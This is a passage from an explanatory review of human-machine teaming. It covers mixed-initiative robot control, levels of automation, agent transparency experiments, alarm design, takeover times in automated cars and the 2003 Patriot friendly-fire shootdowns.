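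The comparison between the controller alone and mixed initiative is cleaner, since people did both in the same experiment and in varied order. Letting the person switch as well saved 18 seconds but slightly increased workload. (One sentence in the journal version's discussion contradicts the paper's averages by ranking the controller-only rule ahead.) On average, the controller made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches under mixed initiative, and for four of the 16 people it made none. If it helped those four, it did so mainly by being available as a backup. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". That confidence frees attention for other work, though it could turn into complacency if the controller later failed.

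The advantage did not carry over to the real robot. People finished significantly faster when they did their own switching than with teleoperation alone, and they reported less workload. Mixed initiative fell between the two, and its driving time did not differ significantly from either. With 12 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Still, it gave good evidence that letting the driver switch modes would speed up a search of those offices, but no evidence that letting the controller switch too would speed it up further.

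These results also complicate the finding that people rarely change modes. Chiou and colleagues' drivers switched about ten times in a seven-minute run, while the controller alone switched three times. Drivers who switched often in the earlier experiment also did so under mixed initiative (correlation 0.85), and switching more often had no clear relation to performance. Much of the switching was probably personal style. Easy controls and half an hour of training may be enough to get operators to use an adaptable system, but not to use it efficiently.

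### Disputes over control

Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result with the real robot mainly to what they call conflict for control. Some drivers went closer to a hazard sign to read it, although they could see it from the middle of the room. Others struggled to get past the box in the doorway. In both cases the robot was no longer moving towards its goal at the speed the expert calculated, so the controller switched to autonomy, and the driver, who had not finished, switched back.

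The switch counts fit this account. Mixed initiative had six more switches per run than the adaptable rule, and the controller made only 3.4 of them. The drivers made the other 2.6 or so, presumably to take control back. Drivers also took longer in runs where the controller switched more often. Disputes may have slowed them down, or slow drivers may just have triggered the controller more.

Many participants said they generally trusted the controller but felt restricted and sometimes found it intrusive. Others thought it redundant because they could easily switch modes themselves. Chiou and colleagues also report that the switching back and forth confused people about what they should be doing. This differs somewhat from ordinary mode confusion because the system announced every switch with an aircraft-style alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice, so a driver could know which mode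 the robot was in but not who should be driving.

The clearest evidence about this controller's safeguards is that a lockout of a couple of seconds was too short. A person reading a sign needs longer than that. A lockout that lasted until the driver gave control back would end the conflict, but it would remove the help if she then became overloaded. Smoothing was not enough by itself, since the pilot version already had it and still switched too often. Chiou and colleagues then added the fuzzy logic and the exception for reversing together, and the simulation went smoothly, but they did not test either separately.

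As further safeguards, they propose that the controller could predict where the driver is heading and recognise a new goal, or explain why control should switch. The two could also negotiate. A driver in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse to hand over, and the controller could insist in a critical situation. Negotiation resembles Horvitz's option of asking, which this controller lacks. A short question would have disrupted the driver in front of the hazard sign less than losing control of the joypad did, though a question every minute might not have.

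In Jiang and Odom's system, the robot chooses whether to seize the initiative, follow the person's command or relinquish control. At each step, software estimates the state of the task and what the person is doing, then looks up the best response in a policy it calculated in advance. The policy accounts for the robot's incomplete view of the situation. A full calculation would also have to model the person's beliefs, including her beliefs about the robot, which is extremely slow. Jiang and Odom instead use her commands, which the robot receives anyway, in place of her beliefs.

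Jiang and Odom's scheme lets a designer grant initiative one function at a time, so a robot may be free to steer around obstacles but not to choose where to search. This limit seems sensible because a robot's sensors usually give it good grounds for avoiding a wall but poor grounds for leaving a room. In their example of a robot choosing where to search, it moves to a new area when the person has spent too long searching one place. But she may have stayed because she heard something, and the robot couldn't tell that from her joystick commands.

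### Checking whether the operator is looking

A dispute can also begin when the machine gives control back. During trials with the Birmingham controller, sensor noise sometimes made autonomous driving worse while the driver was busy with the puzzles. The controller detected poor progress and switched to teleoperation, which gave control to a driver who was not watching the robot.

In *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control* (2021), Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues added an ordinary webcam on top of the screen. A neural network estimates how far the operator's head has turned to one side, and the controller smooths this estimate just as it smooths the error. If the operator is facing away, the robot stays in autonomy or switches to it. Otherwise the rules are much like the old ones. The camera is cheaper than most eye trackers, and the operator does not have to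 wear anything.

Eight people used both versions in a simulated arena of about 24 by 24 metres. They counted cardboard boxes at a series of points and, when asked, judged pairs of 3D objects on a second screen. This time the noise and the puzzles overlapped, so the robot and the person were impaired at the same time.

| Average per person | Earlier controller | With the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration time (seconds) | 242 | 243.5 |
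| Correct answers on the object task | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Workload | 34.9 | 30.4 |
| Frustration | 33.3 | 27.5 |
| Mode switches | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Switches by the controller | 2.0 | 1.75 |

Exploration took the same time, and the other measures were slightly better with the camera, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The abstract describes mixed-initiative systems as "shown to effectively assist the operators", a stronger claim than eight people and a few small trends can support. It is more persuasive that some people became frustrated when the earlier controller gave them control of the robot in the middle of a puzzle, and that Petousakis and colleagues did not see this happen with the camera.

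Head direction is a rough sign of attention. An operator can face the screen while thinking about a radio message, or look down at a paper map because she is planning the robot's next move. The rule also assumes that a robot struggling on its own is better than one left unattended under manual control. That is true of a slow robot among cardboard boxes, but a drone that has lost track of its position near a cliff should probably stop and hover.

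The camera doesn't help with the hazard sign either, because that driver was looking straight at the screen and the controller got her goal wrong.

### What levels leave out

All of these controllers choose between modes with different levels of automation. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue that levels are the wrong starting point for designing a team, because they do not describe how the person and the machine depend on each other.

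Johnson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". The first is self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans a room. The second is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. The Mars rover had little of this, since NASA engineers controlled it tightly. A machine that chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it sits at about level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation. Johnson and colleagues point out that such a machine could count as fully autonomous in the first sense, because it can do the whole task, and as having no autonomy in the second, because it remains subject to the person's direction.

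The order of the levels is also doubtful. A machine that only lists options may already have settled the matter if it filters the list and the person has no other way to learn what the options are, even though it seems to have less power than a machine that chooses among them. A machine's level of autonomy also depends on how large a task we consider. A car that follows an empty road by itself is fully autonomous at following roads but only partly autonomous at driving.

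Sheridan and Verplank's original table was narrower and more detailed than the version most people quote. It applied to "a single elemental decisive step" and listed what the person did as well as what the computer did, with arrows between them. Later writers kept only the computer's half and applied it to whole systems. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

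Instead of assigning a level, Johnson and colleagues fill in a table for each activity, showing what each party does and what it needs from the other. When Drone 4 changed its route in the valley, the operator needed to know the new path, the reason for it and how long she had to object. The drone needed information about the helicopter that only she could provide. The label "level 6" covers her 30-second veto but omits the helicopter, even though the veto mattered because of it.

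Some of these needs are hard constraints that must be met before the work can go ahead, such as an approval the machine must wait for. Others are soft, such as a progress report, a warning, or a remark that it has started to rain. The work can go ahead without them, but usually less well. Johnson and colleagues suggest that support for soft needs is what distinguishes great teams from good ones, an opinion they base on observation.

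In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues criticise adaptive automation and mixed initiative for concentrating on who gets each task and who may act. They accept that control has to shift as circumstances change, but under their alternative, coactive design, designers first work out how the person and machine depend on each other, then build the machine's abilities around those dependencies. One party's ability to help must be matched by the other's ability to accept help. If a person is to help a robot navigate, for example, its navigation software must be able to accept advice partway through, and a robot built to work alone may have no way to do so.

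Johnson's later work on coactive design turns this into three tests. Each party should be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary. These tests explain the trouble in the Birmingham offices better than a level does. The driver could observe the mode, because the system announced it, and could direct the robot by pressing a button, but she had little way to predict when the controller would take over. The controller could observe the robot's speed and direct the robot by taking control, but could not predict that the driver would head for the sign. The webcam let the controller observe more about the driver but didn't help either of them predict the other's actions, so it would not have settled that dispute.

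Defenders of levels of automation, including Mica Endsley, reply that a designer still has to decide how much a machine does by itself, and that this decision measurably affects people. The meta-analysis behind the lumberjack effect supports them, because performance varied with its rankings by degree of automation. But it ranked conditions only within each experiment and took account of the stage of work, which is a more modest use of levels than placing a whole vehicle on a ten-step scale.

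Levels are also shorter than dependency tables. One number can summarise a condition in an experiment or a line in a contract, whereas the table for a single decision has four columns, and a fleet needs many such tables. Johnson and colleagues argue from examples. A fairer test of which method produces fewer disputes would give two design teams the same robot, one with a scale of levels and the other with dependency tables. Until then, a designer can use both. A level is enough to specify that Drone 4 will act unless the operator objects, and the table is a reminder to put the helicopter's route on the map that the operator and the drone both use.

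## What should the display tell the operator?

Putting the helicopter's route on a shared map would give the operator and Drone 4 the same information, but it would not show her where to look first. She has four drones, so she comes to almost every problem from another one. An alert should let her see quickly which machine needs attention, what it is trying to do, what will happen if nobody acts, and how long she has. (The same goes for a fighter pilot's tablet or a dashboard for coding agents.)

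### From a voltage to a deadline

Suppose Drone 2's battery runs low while the operator is studying an image from Drone 3. The simplest alert repeats the sensor reading:

> Drone 2: battery 14.2 V. Warning.

This names the machine and leaves the rest to her. She has to open the drone's track, see how far it is from the landing site, check the wind and work out how long the battery will last. The software already has those figures. If the battery will last another 6 minutes, the flight home takes 3.5 minutes and the team keeps 1 minute in reserve, the drone has to turn back within 6 − 3.5 − 1 = 1.5 minutes. A better alert would give her the result:

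> Drone 2 must turn back within 90 seconds. It is searching the last two lines of the south slope. Without an order, it will finish them and land on the slope. You can order it to return now or land at the road.

The operator may not remember whether silence counts as approval or refusal in this case, so the alert should state what will happen if she gives no order. The countdown should use a cautious estimate of the wind, since she could lose the drone if the deadline is 30 seconds too late.

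### Three levels of transparency

For some decisions, the operator also needs to know why the machine is doing something. Agent transparency is how much a display reveals about a machine's goals, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents the best-known model of it, which adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to describe what an operator needs to know about the machine itself. The table applies the adapted levels to Drone 4's new route.

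| Level | What the display adds | Message about Drone 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goal and proposed action | Proposes to reach the east valley over the ridge instead of along the river |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Rain is moving up the river; the ridge is dry and within the height limit |
| 3 | Expected results, chance of success and uncertainty | Arrives 3 minutes later with 40% battery; the rain may turn towards the ridge; no data on other aircraft |

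In the valley, the last phrase, about other aircraft, would have been the most useful part. A designer has to think of that phrase in advance, because the route planner cannot list factors that its model leaves out. Without it, all three levels could describe a well-reasoned route that leads into the helicopter's path.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues don't think a display always needs all three of their own levels. An operator in a hurry may need only level 1 (the proposed action) and level 3 (the expected result).

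Chen and colleagues also don't expect transparency to increase trust in every case. If a machine is unreliable, a good display should make people trust it less. The operator should accept good advice and reject bad advice, and an experiment has to measure both, because somebody who accepts everything will get every good recommendation right and every bad one wrong. They also list a case in which the operator correctly rejects a bad plan and then replaces it with another bad one.

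Transparency was expected to increase workload, because it gives the operator more to read. Software could offset some of this by calculating some things for her, such as the chance that a plan will succeed.

### Choosing between two plans

Researchers tested the model in IMPACT, a US military project on defending a coastal base with air, ground and sea vehicles. The operator calls a play, and the software chooses vehicles and plans their routes. The operator can then adjust the plan or pick another.

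Mercado and colleagues used a simplified version in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). For each mission, the software offered a preferred plan and a backup, and the participant chose one. Everyone did eight missions at each of three settings:

- the plans alone;
- the plans with reasons, such as each vehicle's speed and sensor coverage, in text and in a chart with a wedge for each factor;
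- the plans with reasons, projections and uncertainty, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

In three of every eight missions, the backup plan was the right choice because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants had received this kind of information in messages beforehand. Someone who always accepted the preferred plan would have been right 62.5% of the time.

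*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports that participants accepted correct recommendations 87% of the time when they saw the reasons behind the plans, 11 percentage points more than when they saw the plans alone. When they also saw the uncertainty, the figure was 89%, which was not a significant further gain. Barnes and colleagues report that participants also accepted fewer wrong recommendations with both fuller displays. Response time and workload did not increase, contrary to Chen and colleagues' expectations.

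The reasons probably helped because participants knew things that the software did not. If a message called for a quiet approach and the reasons included only speed and coverage, a participant could see what was missing. But the software was also wrong unusually often, in three missions out of eight, which gave participants good reason to keep checking. Complacency is worst with automation that has always worked, so the experiment doesn't show that reasons would keep an operator alert through several hundred correct recommendations.

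The experiment could not separate the effects of showing projections and showing uncertainty, because its fullest setting combined them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, separated the two. In one condition, the display showed what was uncertain and what the software had assumed, for example that a search would be quick. Participants performed better with this information, mainly because they rejected more wrong recommendations, but they seemed to find the interface less usable. Bhaskara points out that the published results lack the statistics needed to judge some of these differences.

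### When explanations backfire

A longer explanation can make decisions worse. The clearest evidence comes from RoboLeader, an Army research program in which a software agent manages several robots and reports to a human supervisor. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone while watching for threats. The agent sometimes recommended changing the route, and some recommendations were wrong. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the reason and how old that information was, such as one hour.

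In the first experiment, the map showed events on the current route but nothing about the alternative. Seeing the reason made participants less complacent. Adding the age of the report made them more complacent again, and they performed worse. An hour after a report of fog, the fog may or may not have cleared, so the report's age gave participants more to think about without helping them choose.

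In the second experiment, the map showed events on both routes, and giving the reason made little difference to complacency, presumably because participants could compare the routes for themselves. Showing the age of the report still seemed to do harm, since people who saw it decided faster and performed worse. Differences between individuals also mattered more in this experiment. An explanation's value depends partly on what else the operator can see, and a faster decision may just mean that she has stopped checking.

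Experiments with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad gave weaker results. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) gave three groups, 45 students in total, different versions of the robot's display and asked them questions about the robot as they watched. Awareness did not differ significantly between the groups. Trust rose during the session only in the group that saw the robot's current status and reasons, not in the group that also saw projections and uncertainty. Boyce and colleagues conclude that such displays could improve awareness, but their awareness scores don't support this. In a later experiment with the same kind of robot, projections did improve awareness, but adding uncertainty brought no further benefit.

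People sometimes act on information about uncertainty. In another experiment, the software reported a confidence level for each recommendation. When that level was low, participants took longer, rejected more of the wrong recommendations and accepted fewer of the right ones. The confidence reports brought no overall improvement, possibly because these effects cancelled out.

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues found in 2021. But Barnes and colleagues describe a simulated robot whose written explanations made people less likely to rely on it when they shouldn't.

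An explanation helps an operator most when she can check it against the sensor data. If a drone reports a warm patch that is "probably a person", the alert should show the heat image next to those words, along with the patch's size and temperature. Otherwise the explanation may only make a guess sound more convincing.

### What reviews and professionals add

Reviews suggest that transparency helps on average, but they don't settle how much a display should show. Bhaskara compared the IMPACT, RoboLeader and squad-robot experiments and found that showing the machine's reasons generally improved performance, but the fullest display was not always the best. A 2022 systematic review of 17 controlled experiments by van de Merwe and colleagues found a promising trend towards better awareness and performance without extra workload when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The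 results varied with the task and with how well designers built the information into the main display.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could choose how much to see were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) tested transparency with licensed nuclear operators in realistic simulators. Operators benefited from displays that showed how ordinary automation was working, such as the controllers and interlocks on individual parts of the plant. They did not get the same benefit when the displays showed the workings of an automated agent that ran procedures across the whole plant. A planner for a fleet of drones seems closer to that agent, so its designers shouldn't assume that a benefit found with students will carry over to experienced operators.

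### Alarms that arrive together

Participants in transparency experiments usually consider one recommendation at a time, but in a real failure, messages can arrive faster than anyone can read them. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in about 11 minutes, or about one every 2.4 seconds. Clearer wording would not have given them time to deal with each alarm.

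The drone operator could face a small flood when rain crosses the ridge and every drone requests a new route. Software could combine the requests because they have one cause:

> Rain is crossing the ridge. Four drones propose new routes. Decide on Drone 4 first: 40 seconds left.

Sorting messages by deadline and likely harm is better than sorting them by arrival time, which would put the newest or oldest message on top even when another drone is in more danger. Grouping messages can hide a problem with a single drone, so if one of the four drones is turning back because of a failing motor, it needs a separate alert.

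False alarms give operators more to handle and lead them to distrust all alarms. Suppose software checks for collisions 1,000 times during a shift, and only one check involves real danger. If the software catches 95% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 2% of safe cases, the expected result is 0.95 real alarms and about 20 false ones. Only about one alarm in 22 is real, even though the software looks accurate. Requiring stronger evidence for an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the software would miss more real dangers. A compromise is to save the loud alarm for the most likely and most urgent cases and mark the others on the map without an alarm.

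### Seeing trouble before the alarm

Operators would need fewer alarms if they could see problems developing. One way to make this possible is ecological interface design, which shows a system's physical limits as shapes, sizes or colours so that people can see them without calculating. Chen and colleagues mention using line thickness or icon transparency to show how abstract properties of the system relate to one another.

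The map could draw a boundary around each search drone showing how far it can fly and still get home. The boundary would shrink as the battery drained, and it would shrink more on the downwind side, since the drone would have to fly home against the wind. If the next search line fell outside the boundary, the operator would see the problem well before the 90-second alert. Seppelt and Lee tested a display of this kind for adaptive cruise control in 2007, and drivers responded faster when a situation exceeded what the system could handle. The approach works only for limits that somebody can calculate, and a boundary based on battery and wind would not show the operator the helicopter.

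Timelines show when the operator will be busy rather than where a machine can go. With a timeline, she can end up constantly rearranging the schedule, as Cummings and Mitchell's participants did. A forecast may be more useful for preparing. Before a busy period, she could answer minor requests early or ask a colleague to take one drone.

Sound reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere, so it suits urgent alerts. Touch could do the same, for example through a belt that vibrates on the side where a drone needs help. Neither can convey much detail, so she still needs the screen to find out what is wrong. Both become less useful if they are also used for routine events, because she then has to work out whether each signal matters.

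### Fifteen drones on a virtual table

*FleetScape* combines several of these ideas. The operator wears a headset and sees a three-dimensional model of the site on a virtual table, with a flat map and a written status board nearby. The model shows the drones, their planned paths and the parts of each building they have scanned. To reduce clutter, it shows only the selected drone in detail and uses simple markers for the rest. Sounds signal warnings, landings and finished surfaces.

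In an early version, selecting a drone made the table zoom in, turn and follow it. Pilots reported that this disrupted their awareness of the wider mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom.

Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, each supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting five buildings. The researchers paused each seven-minute run three times to question the pilot about the mission and the drones. In the table, awareness scores run from 0 to 1, and pilots rated their own workload on a ten-point scale.

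| Average | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The designers conclude that pilots can supervise up to about 10 drones while keeping their awareness. The limit may be lower if safety depends on knowing the state of each drone, because pilots' scores for that fell by about a quarter between 5 and 10 drones and hardly changed beyond 10. One pilot would be comfortable with 5 in the real world, thought 10 would be "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

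The fall in points inspected per drone is less informative. The site had 532 points, so 15 drones could inspect an average of at most 35.5 each without repeating any. At least part of the drop would therefore have happened however well the pilots worked. In total, 15 drones inspected about 480 points, compared with about 380 for ten drones and 200 for five.

As the fleet grew, pilots scored higher on one measure of awareness, naming the buildings where drones were working. The designers credit the live scans on the table. But the question may also have become easier, because with 15 drones and five buildings, most buildings probably had a drone at any moment.

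Pilots also worked differently with more drones. One pilot rearranged routes to finish the smaller buildings first when supervising five drones, but with 15 concentrated on keeping them safe and had little attention left for planning. Another repeatedly went through a mental checklist of drone spacing, progress on the buildings, warning sounds and batteries. Several had trouble selecting a moving drone on a crowded table and used the status board instead. They suggested grouping drones by building, and one wanted a schedule of take-offs to know where attention would be needed. A pilot in an earlier trial suggested reporting only the more complex problems.

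These averages are rough because they come from six pilots. Position failures also became more common as the fleet grew, so pilots with larger fleets had more faults to notice as well as more drones to supervise. Because every pilot used the same interface, we can't tell from the study whether the virtual table works better than an ordinary screen. To test that, researchers would have to give the same pilots the same fleet and alerts on a flat map.

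## How much control can an operator keep when events move in seconds?

A countdown on an alert shows the operator how long she has to decide, but that time may still be too short. Her drones could usually hover while she decided, and her shortest deadline was 30 seconds. Missile crews and drivers of automated cars often have less time, and the crews can't delay an incoming missile while they decide.

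### Twelve seconds for a veto

A veto is real only if the operator can notice the problem, understand it, decide and act before it is too late to stop the machine. In an invented example, a missile will hit its target in 30 seconds. The defence system needs 8 seconds to classify it, and an interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach it. This leaves the operator

30 − 8 − 10 = 12 seconds.

Suppose an operator needs 2 seconds to notice the alert, 5 to understand it, 4 to decide and 2 to press the button, a total of 13. Under management by exception, the system fires one second before she can stop it. Under management by consent, she approves the shot one second too late for the interceptor to arrive in time. Either way, she doesn't have enough time to use the final authority the rules may give her.

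Training might cut her average to 9 seconds, but if her times have a standard deviation of 3 seconds, about 15% of her responses will still take longer than the 12 seconds available. A designer who compares only the averages will miss these cases.

Even the faster operator cannot handle two alerts that arrive at the same moment. The first takes her 9 seconds, which leaves 3 seconds for the second, and that also needs 9. She could handle both only if each took 6 seconds or less, and four simultaneous alerts would leave her 3 seconds each. If the second alert arrives at least 6 seconds after the first, she can just manage both.

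The operator can get a little more than 12 seconds. If the display shows the object while the software is still classifying it, she can start assessing it up to 8 seconds earlier, but without the label she is supposed to check. Operators can also abort some interceptors in flight. If she can abort this one until 2 seconds before impact, she has 20 seconds to stop a mistaken shot, though still only 12 seconds to order a shot.

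### How quickly drivers take over

Most measurements of urgent takeovers come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers took over from a car that had been driving itself. Takeover time ran from a request to take over or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 group averages, from 4,556 people, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

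The table shows how much the average changed when experimenters varied one thing and kept the rest the same. Five or fewer studies support each row marked with an asterisk.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 |
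| Any takeover request instead of none | −0.58 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Request by sound instead of by sight alone* | −1.41 |

Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, while people who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to motivation, since a driver who is not rushed may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. They advise designers to give drivers enough time, for example by using longer-range sensors, rather than aim for a low average response time.

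In several experiments, drivers with a high mental workload or a short deadline reacted quickly but then braked or steered dangerously hard. Many laboratories stopped timing once the driver had turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way. A driver can do either without having noticed a lorry in the next lane.

The average of 2.72 seconds is probably also too low for a driver's first real emergency. Most of the studies tested each driver under several conditions, so many drivers had practised, and the reported averages left out people who did not react. However, nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less need to hurry, and this could have made the average too high.

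An earlier review of 11 studies judged that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and another, of 17 studies, concluded that 10 seconds seemed adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe figure because crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep, and averages reveal little about those. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) credits the meta-analysis with showing that longer time budgets also improve takeover performance, but Zhang and colleagues measured only takeover time and took the point about performance from the review of 11 studies.

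Newer research measures the parts of a takeover separately. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness looked back at the road and switched modes sooner, but awareness explained little about how long the more deliberate takeover took. Drivers also reported whether they had had enough time and how likely an accident had seemed. These ratings measure how safe the takeover felt, which reaction times do not, but a driver can feel safe while in danger.

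Most older studies time a driver's reaction from the car's request to take over, but on real roads there may be no request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that many drivers of partially automated cars take over unprompted, so it measures when the driver first acted relative to the moment the automation disengaged. A driver who saw trouble coming and braked early may have made the best takeover of all, but would have no reaction time under the older method.

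### Patriot's two modes

Missile crews can't look through a windscreen to check what the computer reports. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew, after its software classified the aircraft as missiles.

Patriot uses radar to detect and classify objects in the sky, and fires interceptors at aircraft and missiles. Its semi-automatic mode is a form of management by consent, and its automatic mode a form of management by exception. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on the system in the late 1970s, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles.

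Safeguard was built to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where a largely automatic response made sense. Patriot works lower down, in airspace that may be full of friendly aircraft, so it is more likely to misidentify something. Patriot's automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator could influence an engagement.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to carry out every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft emerged afterwards. The Army nevertheless came to trust the mode, reduced crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people who developed the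 system and its training. A member of the 2003 investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery fired in self-defence and killed the jet's two crew members. Caplin (2004), a UK defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure and that the equipment had seemed to the crew to be working normally.

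According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the inquiry also thought Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were much too broad, given the weapons Iraq was known to have. It found the rules of engagement too weak to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal adds that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of its communications equipment. This seems to mean it was working without its usual links to other units, not that it was firing by itself.

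The official accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute to decide whether to engage. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its users, gives less than 10 seconds. The longer figure may cover the whole approach and the shorter one only the final decision, but neither account explains the difference.

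If the crew had under 10 seconds, they could have done little more than accept or reject the computer's label. With a minute, they could have waited, and the inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the UK summary, the crew decided whether to engage, but their approval may not have helped much because the same software supplied the reason to fire.

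### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. This let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. Then Patriot reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, this officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

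Hawley wrote in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the supposed missile and found the jet instead. If the later account is right, the crew could not have recognised the jet by studying the track more carefully, because the track did not come from the jet.

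An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging the evidence in hindsight and the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do. An operator who believes a ballistic missile is coming also has no reason to abort, however many seconds remain.

### A sky full of friendly aircraft

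The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it defended. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

As with the drone operator's collision alarms, a tiny error rate matters when real threats are rare. If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Training crews to trust the system without question makes sense during a heavy missile attack, but it suited these conditions poorly. The Board also criticised unreliable IFF and weak data links, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

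Crews were poorly prepared to question the system. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an Army briefing that said the officers in charge of engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied. The Army's inquiry criticised training for relying on rote drills instead of judgement. The UK summary calls the Tornado battery's crew fully trained, which is consistent with these criticisms if the training standard was too low.

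Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out why this had happened. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Vane was worried about a lack of vigilance and unwarranted trust in automation. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team traced much of the problem to people who, years earlier, had automated functions without working out what the crew would still have to do or whether a crew could do it. *Machine Failing* (2024), which also examines the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner, similarly treats flawed software development as a cause of such accidents.

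### Changes after the shootings

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, first withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries now needed the Air Force's specific permission for each shot. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission, so Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

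The U.S. Army (2004) announced changes to hardware, software and procedures. It then tested a new Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters. The center would move the firing decision from the two people in a battery's control van to a larger team with a fuller picture of the air battle. More people may catch more mistakes, but they need time to talk to one another, so the test had to show that the center improved decisions without making them too late.

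During the test, which finished in 2006, friendly-fire shootings and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. Hawley partly blames the crews' preparation, because they had attended the planned training but had not reached the required performance. This also makes the centre's design hard to judge, since a poorly trained crew could perform badly even with a good one.

By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added oversight to firing decisions. Crews trained on cases like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications. But training had not become much longer, and people still moved to other jobs before becoming really proficient. Similar mistakes continued in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone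 is sitting at the controls.

### Fighter pilots with uncrewed wingmen

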